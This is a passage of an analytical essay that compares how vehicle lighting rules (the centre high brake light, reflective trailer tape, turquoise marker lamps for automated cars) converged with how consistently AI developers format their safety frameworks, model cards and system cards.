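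Their preferred explanation is that drivers got used to the lamp. It stood out during the trials because almost no other cars had one, but drivers later saw it constantly and perhaps stopped paying it special attention. The pattern of crashes gives this some support. Early evaluations suggested that the lamp was especially good at preventing collisions of three or more vehicles, because a driver could see it through the car in front. By 1989–95, it reduced rear impacts by 5.5 percent in two-vehicle collisions but by only 2.5 percent in larger ones. A lamp two cars ahead is easier to ignore than one directly in front, although taller vehicles and tinted glass may also have blocked the view.

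Novelty doesn't fully explain the effect, which was smaller in 1986, when the lamp was newest, than in 1987. Kahane and Hertz acknowledge that they expected otherwise. The effect also levelled off from 1989 while the share of cars with the lamp continued to rise, which suggests that most drivers had already adjusted by then. *Effectiveness estimates for center high-mounted stop lamps* (Farmer, 1996), an independent study of insurance claims, found a 5 percent reduction over 1986–91, close to Kahane and Hertz's average for their whole period.

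The trials overstated the lasting benefit about eightfold, but the rule was still a good one because the lamp was cheap and rear-end crashes were common. With a lasting benefit of 4.3 percent, Kahane and Hertz expected the lamp to prevent at least 92,000 police-reported crashes a year once every car and light truck had it. It would save $655 million a year in property damage and cost about $206 million. The lamp had little or no effect on fatal crashes.

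### Red and white tape on trailers

At night, drivers may not see a trailer ahead of them or across the road until they are too close to stop. Retroreflective tape on the trailer sends light from their headlamps back towards them. Rules that make vehicles easier to notice in this way are called conspicuity rules.

In 1980, NHTSA began laboratory and field studies to find truck markings that helped drivers recognise a truck and judge its distance and closing speed. The best was a strip of alternating colours around the edges of the sides and rear. A fleet trial in 1983–85 then compared 3,820 van trailers, half of them marked with tape. Each half covered 106 million miles. The tape was either red and white or blue and white, and to save money the trial used less of it than the earlier studies had recommended. *The Effectiveness of Retroreflective Tape on Heavy Trailers* (Morgan, 2001) reports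 that other vehicles hit the marked trucks 15 percent less often than the unmarked ones.

NHTSA amended FMVSS 108 in December 1992. The rule covers trailers built from December 1993 that are at least 80 inches wide and have a weight rating above 10,000 pounds, apart from a few exempt types. Makers may use tape or reflectors, but almost all chose tape. The compliance publisher J. J. Keller sets out the required pattern:

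- Red and white segments at least 2 inches wide must alternate along each side and cover at least half its length.
- A continuous red and white strip must run across the rear, with another on the underride bar, which stops cars sliding beneath the trailer.
- Pairs of white strips, each 12 inches long, must mark the two upper corners of the rear.

The crash evidence supported reflective tape in general, but not the red-and-white pattern in particular. The exact colours were based more on the visibility studies and the value of a uniform appearance. A driver who sees only red and white segments in the dark can recognise a trailer, but only if other trailers carry the same markings.

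The pattern spread faster than the rules required. In March 1999 the Federal Highway Administration issued a second rule, which required interstate trucking firms to mark their older trailers by June 2001 but let them use other colours until June 2009. Nearly half of the pre-1993 trailers in Morgan's crash records for 1997–99 already had tape. Of those with tape in 1999, at least 86 percent in each of the two states had the federal pattern or something similar, ten years before it became compulsory for them.

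### How daylight crashes isolate the effect of the tape

Existing crash databases did not record whether a trailer had reflective tape, so NHTSA asked the Florida Highway Patrol and the Pennsylvania State Police to fill in an extra form after each tractor-trailer crash they investigated. The forms covered 10,959 crashes over two years in each state.

Simply counting crashes would not have been enough, because trailers with tape may differ from the others in age, upkeep or the roads they use. Morgan used two kinds of control. The first was crashes that tape on the side and rear can't affect, namely those in which the truck hit something with its front or no other vehicle was involved. The second was daylight, when tape should matter much less. These are the Florida figures:

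| Trailer and light | Another vehicle hit the side or rear | Control crashes |
|---|---|---|
| No tape, dark | 285 | 314 |
| No tape, daylight | 648 | 875 |
| Tape, dark | 526 | 632 |
| Tape, daylight | 1,024 | 1,231 |

For trailers without tape, there were 314 control crashes in the dark for every 875 in daylight. If side and rear impacts followed the same pattern, the 648 in daylight would imply about 232.5 in the dark (648 × 314 ÷ 875). There were 285, or 1.23 times as many, apparently because the trailers were hard to see.

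The same calculation for trailers with tape gives 1,024 × 632 ÷ 1,231, or about 525.7. The actual number was 526, so the ratio is 1.00 and there is no excess. Dividing 1.00 by 1.23 gives about 0.82, an 18 percent reduction.

The estimate depends heavily on the daylight figures. Using only the crashes in the dark, the same table gives a reduction of about 8 percent. But in daylight, trailers with tape had about 12 percent more side and rear impacts, relative to control crashes, than trailers without it. Morgan assumes that the two groups of trucks would also differ by this much at night, and corrects for it. This assumption is reasonable but unproven. If the difference exists only by day, the tape's true effect in Florida is closer to 8 percent.

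In Pennsylvania, the reduction was 38 percent, or about 31 percent without the daylight correction. Morgan estimates a reduction of 29 percent for both states together, plus or minus 10 points. The reduction was 41 percent on unlit roads but was not statistically significant at dawn, at dusk or under street lights. This contrast is probably the best evidence that the tape itself prevents crashes, because a general difference between taped and untaped trucks would be unlikely to disappear under street lights. Clean tape reduced rear impacts in the dark by 53 percent, compared with 27 percent for dirty tape.

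It is less clear whether the tape helps in daylight. The tape maker 3M, summarising a later NHTSA report, says the fleet trial found an unexpected 16 percent reduction by day, compared with 21 percent in the dark. Morgan found no sign of a daylight benefit but considered the available method flawed because it had no further control group. If the tape does help by day, using daylight as the baseline understates its effect at night. Morgan estimated that tape on every heavy trailer would save 191 to 350 lives a year.

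### What this kind of evidence needs

Both evaluations needed a great many crashes, fairly consistent police records of them, and vehicles with and without the device on the same roads. The results become much less useful when one of these is missing. Kahane and Hertz had records of 17,735 cars in fatal rear-impact crashes, but these were too few to give a stable estimate for the high brake light, which went from roughly 14 percent worse in 1991 to 14 percent better in 1994. When NHTSA studied LED brake lights, it could not reach a firm conclusion because all 17 models that had switched to them had changed their rear lighting layout or their whole design at the same time.

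AI incidents offer very little of this. Serious ones are few and so varied that a total would mean little. Developers usually report their own incidents, and California keeps the reports it receives confidential, so outside researchers have no equivalent of a police file. There is also no good comparison group, because the few frontier developers tend to change their models, safeguards and documents together, much as carmakers did with LED lamps. A narrow safeguard against a common kind of misuse would be easier to study. A developer could switch it on for a random half of its users and count successful attempts, though it would then be assessing its own product. A common format for system cards is much harder to test this way, because it could prevent harm only through what readers do with the information.

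## Signals on automated vehicles: many designs, few permitted forms

NHTSA had several fleet trials to rely on when it required the high brake light. Regulators writing rules for lights on self-driving cars have no comparable evidence, because such cars are still fairly rare and nobody has shown that the lights prevent crashes. Even so, the designs have narrowed from the animated eyes, smiles and projected crosswalks that companies and researchers proposed over little more than ten years. The draft rules mostly concern a plain turquoise lamp.

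SAE sorts cars into levels from 0 to 5, and the rules depend on the difference between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, a car has only driver support, which may steer and brake while a person constantly watches the road. From Level 3, a car has an automated driving system, which does all the driving while engaged. The person in a Level 3 car can look away but must take over when prompted. A Level 4 car needs no one to take over in the conditions it was built for. External signalling means the lights, displays or sounds that show people outside an automated vehicle what it is doing.

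### From a "jungle" of designs to a few

Google filed the first known patent for a signal on automated vehicles in 2013. Research grew quickly from 2018. One review had found 70 concepts for such signals by 2020, and researchers began to call the field a jungle.

Tran and colleagues examined whether research on external signalling for automated vehicles was converging, diverging or stalling. In July 2025 they searched four databases and found 2,400 records. Removing duplicates left 1,961, and screening left 512. They added 108 publications from the reference lists of earlier reviews, for a total of 620. External signalling was the main subject of 563.

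One of the three researchers coded every publication by hand, recording its topics, the road users it covered and the type of vehicle. A second checked a tenth of the screening decisions, and software flagged possible omissions in the coding. Some categories, such as the type of road user, relied on titles and abstracts alone, so those counts may be low.

The industry search began with the 2020 review and then extended to the websites and press coverage of 47 companies, including carmakers, robotaxi operators and delivery-robot makers. It separated patents and concept designs from signals that companies had put on the road.

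The studies covered many ways for a car to communicate. Of these, 163 examined lights and 153 examined screens, followed by human-like features such as eyes (47), sound (44), images projected onto the road (37), and mechanical arms or other moving parts (7). Pedestrians featured in 424 studies and drivers in 73. Only 10 studies looked at real deployments or tests on the road.

The 29 industry concepts for passenger cars were at least as varied. Jaguar gave a vehicle virtual eyes, Semcon designed a car that smiled, and Audi proposed a laser that would spell "Stop!" to pedestrians. Mercedes showed a car that projected a crosswalk in front of itself. Volvo suggested directional sound.

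Tran and colleagues found only 10 deployments on passenger cars, and most were simpler. Zoox, a robotaxi company, used coloured lights and familiar-looking turn signals. Baidu and Pony.ai relied mainly on vehicle movement. WeRide used an ordinary horn, in line with local driving habits. Regulators had accepted even less, and their rules dealt mostly with lighting and colour. For example, one UN regulation allows vehicles to project symbols onto the road only in white.

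Tran and colleagues describe a funnel in which researchers and concept designers explore many designs, companies deploy the few that hold up in daily use, and regulators write even fewer into rules.

The fall from 29 concepts to 10 deployments is weak evidence that many designs narrow to a few permitted forms. Carmakers build concept cars to attract attention at shows, and almost any product has more concepts than launches. The study also didn't follow individual designs from concept to deployment. The change in the kind of signal is more convincing, since no carmaker in the sample seems to have put eyes or a smile on a passenger car in service, though Navya and Drive.ai did try text, symbols and emoji on working vehicles.

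Waymo, by contrast, added signals after its cars were in service. In 2020 it fitted LED domes to the cars' roofs that displayed an identifier to help riders find their car. By 2023 the domes also showed symbols to warn of pedestrians crossing or passengers getting in and out, and alerted cyclists when a door was about to open. The cars could also speak to emergency crews. Waymo added a melody to help riders with poor sight find the car and, in 2025, the reversing beeps that the law required.

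### What has to be the same everywhere

Waymo's identifier and melody are for its own customers, who can learn them from the company, so other operators don't need to use the same ones. But a passing cyclist needs to understand a warning from a Waymo even though they may never have seen one before.

Tran and colleagues make a similar distinction. They want a universal minimum that fixes a few parameters for every automated vehicle, such as permitted colours, brightness, flashing patterns, mounting positions and when the signal comes on. Beyond this minimum, companies and countries could add extensions for local conditions or particular groups. A vehicle might need to communicate more in a shared street than at a junction with traffic lights, and more in a city where automated cars are new.

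Their model is the turn signal. Regulators fix its colour, visibility and flash rate, but carmakers can use a simple bulb or a strip of LEDs that sweeps sideways. The example is a little weaker than they suggest, because American and UN rules still differ on the colour of rear turn signals, so the minimum is not fully universal even for a device that every car has.

### Whether anyone needs these signals

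Researchers broadly agree that pedestrians and automated vehicles need some way to interact, but they disagree about whether the vehicle needs a special device for it.

Sceptics of extra signals point out that pedestrians mostly watch how a car moves. In "ghost driver" experiments, a hidden person drives a car that looks empty, and the cues people take from its movement largely still work. On this view, automated cars don't need new signals to replace the driver. Such signals would compete for people's attention, and pedestrians might trust a light more than they should.

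Supporters reply that a driver also makes eye contact and gestures, which an empty car can't do. Motion is sometimes ambiguous, and a signal can convey things that motion can't, such as whether a computer or a person is driving. Surveys suggest that road users would like the signals, though people may want a device that does little for them.

This remains unsettled, partly because the results depend on the method. Virtual-reality studies tend to find clear benefits, while studies with physical prototypes have more mixed results. Tran and colleagues considered pooling the findings statistically but did not, because studies used the same names for different measures and often omitted effect sizes. Only 14 publications dealt with malfunctions, misleading signals and similar failures.

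They think the dispute is too binary, and ask instead when a signal helps, whom it helps and what form it should take. They cite as a precedent pedestrian crossings that make a sound for blind people. In the United States, major organisations of blind people once disagreed about whether such crossings were necessary. The argument later shifted to which junctions should have them and what kind of sound to use.

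The turquoise lamp avoids much of this dispute because it shows only that an automated driving system is in control. It doesn't show whether the car has seen a pedestrian or is about to stop, which is what much of the research was about. The funnel is therefore a slightly misleading picture of how regulators chose. They mostly took up a different and easier problem, which matters at least as much to police officers and other drivers, rather than simply adopting the best-tested answer to the pedestrian's problem.

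### How turquoise became the favourite

The idea of a special signal for automated vehicles is older than most of the research on it. Bryant Walker Smith recalls in *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves* that Nevada debated one in 2011, while writing rules for automated driving. Bruce Breslow, who then ran the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, called it the "Bresbulb".

SAE International published J3134, a voluntary recommended practice for marker lamps on automated vehicles, in May 2019. The current ten-page version, *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (2025), followed a five-year review. It covers how the lamps should perform, where they go and when they switch on. The lamps are turquoise, or blue-green.

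Electronic Design's *How to Tell When a Mercedes-Benz Vehicle is Driving Itself* (2024) reports that California and Nevada gave Mercedes-Benz the world's first approvals for turquoise marker lights, for use with its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot. In explaining its choice, the company says that other road users recognise the colour quickly and that it did better than other colours in tests of physiological and psychological factors.

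Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* describes the American lamps as a test that ran between 2023 and 2025, and it is unclear whether Mercedes still sells cars with them in either state. In Germany, where Drive Pilot was available in a production car, Mercedes planned to try the lamps only on test vehicles. Interia's *Turkusowe światła obowiązkiem w autach. Mają jedno konkretne zadanie* reports that the company was the first to get German approval for such tests and that new rules will also cover the Czech Republic.

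Singapore was the only country in Tran and colleagues' review with an enacted rule written for automated vehicles. In their summary table, they describe the 2024 rule as requiring distinctive lighting that shows when a vehicle is in automated mode. Elsewhere they describe it more cautiously, as a law on trials that lets the authorities impose such requirements.

A 2021 draft of China's standard for signalling lamps reserved automated-driving lamps for cars at Level 3 and above and set out their colour and light distribution. The final standard, GB 5920-2024, omitted the whole clause. Gasgoo's *External Driver-Assistance Indicator Lights Banned for Failing to Meet China's National Standards* (2026) recounts this history but doesn't explain the omission.

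The Chinese draft and SAE's document were similar enough for one car to demonstrate both. In October 2023, experts from Germany and from OICA, the international carmakers' association, showed the UN lighting group a test vehicle with turquoise lamps. The vehicle followed the basic concepts of both documents, according to *AVSR task force demonstration of ADS marker lamps* (2023) from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the vehicle forum.

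### Seven years in the UN task force

The lighting group had a task force on signals for automated vehicles by 2019. Its first job was to decide whether safety required these vehicles to signal their status and their next actions. UNECE's *Outcome of the discussion on AV signalling requirements* (2019) records that the task force could not decide.

In 2022 the UN's experts on automated vehicles recommended against requiring automated cars to have extra lamps, according to UNECE's *AVSR task force progress report to GRE* (2022). The experts added that the lamps cars already have might be suitable for signalling that a car in trouble was bringing itself to a safe stop.

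The lighting group continued its work on the lamps anyway. In April 2025 Japan presented a survey asking drivers in Japan, the United States, Britain and Germany whether they saw a need for them. UNECE's *ADS vehicle marker lamps* (2025) reports that the chair then encouraged the task force to draft a separate UN regulation. By October there was an outline of the regulation. SAE International's *SAE J3134 Automated Driving System (ADS) marker lamp* (2025) includes an excerpt from that session's report, in which Japan stressed that the lamp rules should be ready by mid-2026, when the UN expected to finish its main regulation on automated driving.

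Carmakers were much less keen, and in April 2026 OICA told the lighting group that the industry did not want a mandate. According to a summary by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, OICA saw no demonstrated net safety benefit in real traffic. It also worried that the lamps would help people pick out automated vehicles to attack or rob, and that somebody could fake the signal. The worry about attacks is plausible, since researchers have already seen people harass automated vehicles, but a robotaxi covered in sensors is easy to recognise without a lamp.

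UNECE's proposal *ADS marker lamps* (September 2026) also bases the case for the lamps mainly on benefits other than preventing crashes: social acceptance, easier traffic management and enforcement, and smooth passage for emergency vehicles. These are plausible. A police officer who sees somebody watching a film behind the wheel, for example, needs to know whether the car is driving itself. But these benefits are hard to count, and nobody has measured them as Kahane and Hertz measured the high brake light.

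In June 2026 the task force received detailed specifications from GTB, an international group of lighting experts. GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026) sets the following values:

| | Front lamps | Rear lamps | Side lamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory or optional, depending on vehicle length |
| Colour | Blue-green turquoise | Blue-green turquoise | Blue-green turquoise |
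| Intensity by day | 50–300 cd | 20–120 cd | Varies by type |
| Intensity at night | 10–125 cd | 4–42 cd | Varies by type |
| Minimum height | 250 mm | 250 mm | 250 mm |
| Switching | Automatic only | Automatic only | Automatic only |

The day and night ranges overlap, so on these figures a front lamp fixed at any intensity from 50 to 125 candelas would comply at all hours, as would a rear lamp fixed at 20 to 42. A simple lamp could therefore be enough, but a carmaker that wanted a brighter one by day would have to dim it at night.

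The ban on manual switching protects the meaning of the signal, because a driver who could turn the lamp on by hand could use it as an excuse for looking at a phone.

These numbers make the draft look more finished than it was. UNECE's *Autonomous Vehicle Signalling Requirements* (2026), the report of the task force's March meeting, and UNECE's *TF AVSR*, its April status report, left many issues open. UNECE's *AV signalling* (2026) put more questions to governments in July. The main ones were:

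- whether the lamps conflict with the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic
- whether tractors, small four-wheeled vehicles and trucks driving in a convoy should have them
- whether a rear lamp should be compulsory
- whether the light may pulse, and whether its intensity should change with conditions
- what counts as day and what counts as night
- whether a lamp on the roof could replace the lower ones
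- whether marker lamps may share a housing with turn signals or other lamps, or replace some of them
- whether the lamps should stay on when the vehicle is parked

Some of these are details, but the first could decide whether countries bound by the convention can allow the lamps at all.

### What the lighting group decided in autumn 2026

The draft had become less demanding by September. GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), that month's working version, sets requirements for the lamps "if fitted" and tentatively says that nothing stops a country from prohibiting them. UNECE's *ADS marker lamps*, a set of comments from the task force's chair, proposes requiring a car to keep the lamps off while driving itself in a country that doesn't allow them.

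Under this world standard, two neighbouring countries could approve the same lamp, and a self-driving truck might still have to turn it off at the border. American motorists around 1915 had a similar problem with headlamps at state lines, although the truck could make the change in software.

The lighting group met from 20 to 23 October and saw a first draft of the whole regulation but did not adopt it. According to the session report excerpted by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan wanted to finish without delay but listed several points that still needed discussion, including the position and brightness of the lamps. Japan, France and OICA wanted the rules to cover trailers. The European Commission and the Netherlands had reservations about turquoise itself and suggested consulting the UN's road traffic forum, which deals with how people behave on the road. The chair asked the task force to prepare an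 official document for the next session.

The objection to the colour is the most surprising, because colour had seemed the most settled part of the design. The excerpt gives no reason for the objection. Bluish lamps have caused trouble before, as with Chrysler's Super Lite.

Whether the lamps will be compulsory also remains open. GlobalAutoRegs lists a proposal from the task force's chair that would make rear lamps compulsory, and another document that would require them at the front as well. Under both, the lamps would light only in countries that require their use.

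### Turquoise on cars that need a driver

While the task force discussed lamp brightness, carmakers in China had begun to use turquoise lamps on cars that had only Level 2 driver support rather than automated driving. Smith found such cars from more than one manufacturer in the showrooms of an ordinary Chinese shopping mall, with the lamps by the headlights, along the bumper or on the mirrors.

Smith worried about the signal's future use, not about shoppers being misled immediately, since few people yet associated turquoise with automated driving. The lamp is useful only if it never lights up on a car that needs a driver's attention. If some Level 2 cars show it too, an officer who sees a person asleep in a turquoise-lit car can't tell whether to intervene, because the answer is "maybe no but also maybe yes". The lamp then stops being a reliable signal even on Level 3 cars that use it correctly.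 Smith urged regulators to watch for turquoise on new, imported and modified cars so that they could at least keep the option of using it.

At the time, Smith had hardly seen such lamps on personal vehicles in use, but they soon spread. Carscoops' *China Is Banning The Turquoise Self-Driving Lights That Were Never Actually Legal* (2026) traces the trend to Li Auto in 2022 and says most Chinese brands followed. By the summer of 2026, hundreds of thousands of cars had the lamps, and other road users complained that some were too bright or at eye level. Gasgoo reports that the great majority were on cars with driver support and that carmakers added them to follow a trend. The Carscoops headline still calls them self-driving lights, which supports Smith's point.

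Tran and colleagues largely missed this development. They write that most publicly documented automated vehicles in China seemed to have no dedicated signals, and they admit that Chinese practice is poorly recorded in English. They were also looking for signals on automated vehicles, and most of these cars weren't automated. Researchers studying how designs converge can easily overlook products that copy a design without its function.

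Chinese law had arguably prohibited the lamps from the start. The mandatory standard GB 4785, in force since July 2020, allows only white, red and amber or yellow lights on the outside of ordinary cars. For several years nobody seems to have enforced this against turquoise lamps. In July 2026, the industry ministry reportedly told testing agencies to reject new models with them.

TechNode's *China reportedly moves to bar blue ADAS lights* (2026) reports that that measure covers new applications for approval, starting with the ministry's 410th batch, and that officials were still considering what to do about vehicles already sold. Models approved earlier can presumably stay on sale with their lamps for now.

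In October the ministry proposed a more precise rule. Gasgoo's *Official Stance* (2026) describes a draft revision of GB 4785 that would allow cyan lamps only on cars at Level 3 and above. The lamps would come on automatically with the automated system, with no switch for the driver, and stay off whenever the car was operating at Level 2 or below. The 2021 draft had a similar clause that later disappeared, but the ministry now also has to deal with many cars that use the signal wrongly.

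The episode shows that companies have a reason to fit a turquoise lamp without the automated driving system it is meant to signal. Unlike a brake light, the lamp suggests that a car is more advanced than others on the road. AI safety disclosures can create a similar incentive. A developer may gain from having a document called a safety framework, whatever the document commits it to, unless a law or an outside reader insists on particular contents.

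### Three drafts and one colour

The United States made its own proposal in the same week as the UN meeting and the Chinese draft. On 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps* (2026), NHTSA announced a plan to amend FMVSS 108, which currently allows an extra lamp only if it doesn't impair the required ones. Under the plan, as Potter describes it, manufacturers could choose whether to fit cyan lamps. Those that did would need between four and eight, all steady and at least 15 inches above the ground, and could not add other cyan lights along the body. The lamps would be on only while nobody had to watch the road.

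The American, Chinese and UN drafts all use roughly the same blue-green, whether they call it cyan or turquoise, and all tie the lamp to a working automated driving system. None would let a Level 2 car display the lamp.

Small differences have already appeared. NHTSA's minimum mounting height of fifteen inches, about 380 mm, is well above the 250 mm in the UN specifications of June. NHTSA's minimum of four lamps includes one on each side, while the UN specifications made side lamps optional on some vehicles. A carmaker could satisfy both by fitting all four lamps and mounting them a little higher. If Europe or the UN chose another colour, that difference would be far more expensive to work around.

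Most of the agreement so far probably comes from companies signalling to the same audience. The lamp needs a colour that no other road signal uses, and SAE had proposed one before most companies had to choose. The savings from common parts are modest. One Chinese lighting supplier told Gasgoo that the July ban would have little effect because the lamps were a small business and easy to leave out of new designs. Some LED makers that had invested in the special colour stood to lose a little money.

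This also means that the design is still easy to change. When the United States and Europe began trying to harmonise their headlamps, each already had factories and millions of cars built to its own rules. The three drafts for marker lamps come before mass production of Level 3 cars, so they can still be aligned cheaply. The colour was nearly settled before any binding world rule existed. As of early December 2026, there is still no such rule, and the UN task force has not submitted its official text.

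## How alike AI developers' safety disclosures are today

Frontier developers now cover much the same topics in their safety documents, but they have done much less to present the information in a common form. They rarely report test results that readers can compare across companies.

### Which topics the safety frameworks share

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. METR's first comparison of frameworks, in August 2024, covered three, and the latest edition, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), covers twelve.

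A promise made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 probably explains much of this growth. Sixteen companies agreed there to publish a framework, and four more joined later. By late 2025 twelve of the twenty had done so. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not, including France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. Governments were preparing laws at the same time, so it is hard to say how many of the twelve would have published without the promise.

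METR looked for nine elements in each framework:

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | – |
| Internal or outside oversight | 12 | – |
| A plan for updating the framework | 12 | – |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
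| Timing of tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

By this count, the twelve frameworks contain 89 of a possible 108 elements, or 82 percent. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 contain all nine elements, while Cohere's contains four.

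The elements that every company includes are also the easiest to promise, because a company can commit to some safeguards, some oversight and occasional updates without giving up much. Fewer companies describe what would make them stop building a model, and fewer still promise to test it in the way most likely to reveal something dangerous.

The frameworks also mostly cover the same risks. All except Cohere's cover biological or chemical weapons, and at least ten cover cyberattacks. Six cover the risk that AI will speed up AI research, though all six companies name it differently. For example, OpenAI calls it "AI Self-improvement" and Google DeepMind calls it "Machine Learning R&D".

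### Same topics, different promises

METR's table records whether an element is present, which is an easy standard to meet. The table lists xAI as having capability thresholds, but xAI's document only describes thresholds that the company "may utilize". Its oversight element includes intentions as well as firm arrangements.

The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, is more critical. It acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, but argues that these have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear rules about who makes decisions. METR's table credits all five companies with the oversight element, so a framework can cover oversight and still omit what would let an outsider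 check on the company.

The thresholds show the same problem in more detail. METR quotes the definitions that each company uses for weapons risks, often abbreviated as CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). These are four of them, as they stood in December 2025:

| Company and threshold | Who gets help from the model | What they could then do | Baseline for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
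| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain a CBRN weapon, and deploy it | None given |
| OpenAI, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause more expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |
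| Microsoft, High | Experts, or people with medium skills | Develop and deliver a novel threat (experts) or a known one (medium skills) | None given |

All four thresholds address roughly the same risk, but one model could cross some of them and not others. Suppose a model helps a chemistry graduate make a known toxin but doesn't help them spread it. That model could meet OpenAI's threshold, which mentions only creating the threat, but might not meet Anthropic's, which also requires deploying it. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on expected harm, so applying it requires estimating how likely an attack is and how bad it would be, as well as what users can learn from the model.

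OpenAI and Microsoft both have a level called High, but Microsoft's includes meaningful help to an expert working on a novel threat, while OpenAI's covers only novices and known threats. A reader who sees "High" in both companies' documents could easily assume that they have found the same thing. A turquoise lamp on a car that needs a driver misleads people in a similar way, although each company is using "High" correctly by its own definition.

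Microsoft argues that defining its thresholds in words rather than numbers gives it flexibility across different models and contexts while the understanding of frontier risks is still developing. This is a reasonable argument against fixing a measurement too early, and the history of the sealed-beam headlamp supports it. But flexibility doesn't require each company to choose a different baseline or kind of attacker. The companies could agree on common wording now and revise it together as they learn more.

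Each AI developer revises its own safety framework. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's framework from September 2023 to May 2025, and five more since February 2026. Anthropic's system card of September 2026 uses the names CB-1 and CB-2 for biological thresholds, so the names in METR's comparison were out of date within a year. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse changes it made in version 3.0. A carmaker that wanted a new headlamp had to persuade a regulator, and other carmakers could then use it too. An AI developer can rewrite its voluntary framework without a regulator's approval, so it can make improvements faster, but two developers' frameworks can also become less alike at any time.

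### Headings and house styles

The wider evidence on format comes mostly from model cards, which are documents that describe what a model is for, how its developer trained and tested it, and where it fails. Researchers at Google proposed the format in 2019, and Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, later built it into its service. Most model cards are much shorter than frontier developers' system cards.

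*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face and the documents for five frontier models. It found 947 different section names and used software to group those with similar meanings. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and licences under 8.

The total of 947 overstates the inconsistency a little. Those four topics account for only 195 of the names, and some of the others may be headings that make sense for just one model. The 97 names for usage are better evidence of inconsistency, because nearly every model card has to explain how to use the model. A regulator collecting that information automatically would have to search for all 97 names, and would still miss it if a developer used a new one.

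Technical topics were also more common than safety topics. Over 90 percent of the Hugging Face cards covered the model's architecture, computing needs and evaluation metrics. About 65 percent covered safety evaluation, often only superficially.

The disclosures for frontier models differed mostly in emphasis. Google's document for Gemini 3 had detailed sections on training data and sustainability. xAI concentrated on what Grok 4.1 refused to do and how well it withstood attacks. Meta's material on Llama 4 included its environmental footprint. OpenAI gave the most space to safety tests of GPT-5. Anthropic's reporting on Claude 4.5 was the most detailed and included studies of the model's welfare.

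Mamirov and colleagues also scored 50 models for completeness. Their software searched for public documentation, and three language models voted on whether each topic was detailed, merely mentioned or absent. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80 percent, while most developers fell below 60 percent. These scores are only a rough guide, because the researchers chose the weights themselves and the paper describes 23 subsections but lists 36. xAI scored well even though its framework has only six of METR's nine elements. A company can document its models thoroughly without committing itself to much, or make extensive commitments while documenting its models poorly.

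Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, looked at a larger group, the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 2026. All are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained model and run it. Almost all of them (498) had a model card, and 376 had fields specifically about safety, but only 106 came with an acceptable use policy.

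To compare the cards, the researchers converted the text of each one into a list of numbers, so that cards with similar wording had similar numbers. They then plotted the results and used an algorithm to group them. Several groups matched particular developers, but the cards from a mix of other developers remained scattered.

This is partly to be expected, since a company that releases ten versions of a model will copy much of the text from one card to the next, and all ten describe similar products. The finding still shows that standardisation is happening mostly within companies rather than between them. The same was probably true of early lamp makers, since a firm had good reason to repeat its own design but little reason to copy a rival's.

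Chae and colleagues also tested whether popular models had fuller documentation. They compared the number of words related to safety and governance in each card with the model's downloads. Popularity explained less than 1 percent of the variation in word count. They conclude that neither demand nor spontaneous standardisation is shaping the documents.

That conclusion matters for the comparison with lamps because it suggests that readers put little pressure on developers. But all 500 models were already among the most downloaded, so the study can't show how they differ from obscure ones. Counting keywords is also a crude way to measure depth, since one vague sentence about bioweapons would raise the count. And people who download a free model are not the same readers as a bank or a regulator examining a frontier system. So the study is evidence that popularity alone doesn't produce good documents,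 but it is weaker evidence that no audience could lead developers to write them.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest system cards

Frontier developers have more money and more attentive readers than most companies on Hugging Face, so their system cards are a fairer test of how alike safety disclosures are. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI published its card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol eight days later.

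The two cards already differ in what their paired model names describe. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, offered at two levels of access. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. In the other card, Astra and Sol are separate models with different abilities.

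The table draws on two 2026 posts by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Mowshowitz reads each major card on release and gives the section numbers.

| Topic | Anthropic's card | OpenAI's card |
|---|---|---|
| Tests under the company's own safety framework | Section 2 | Section 2 |
| Biological risks | 2.2 | 2.1.1 |
| Cyber risks | A separate section 3 | 2.1.2 |
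| AI that acts alone or improves itself | Part of section 2, under "autonomy" | 2.1.3, "AI self-improvement" |
| Safeguards | Section 4 | 2.2 |

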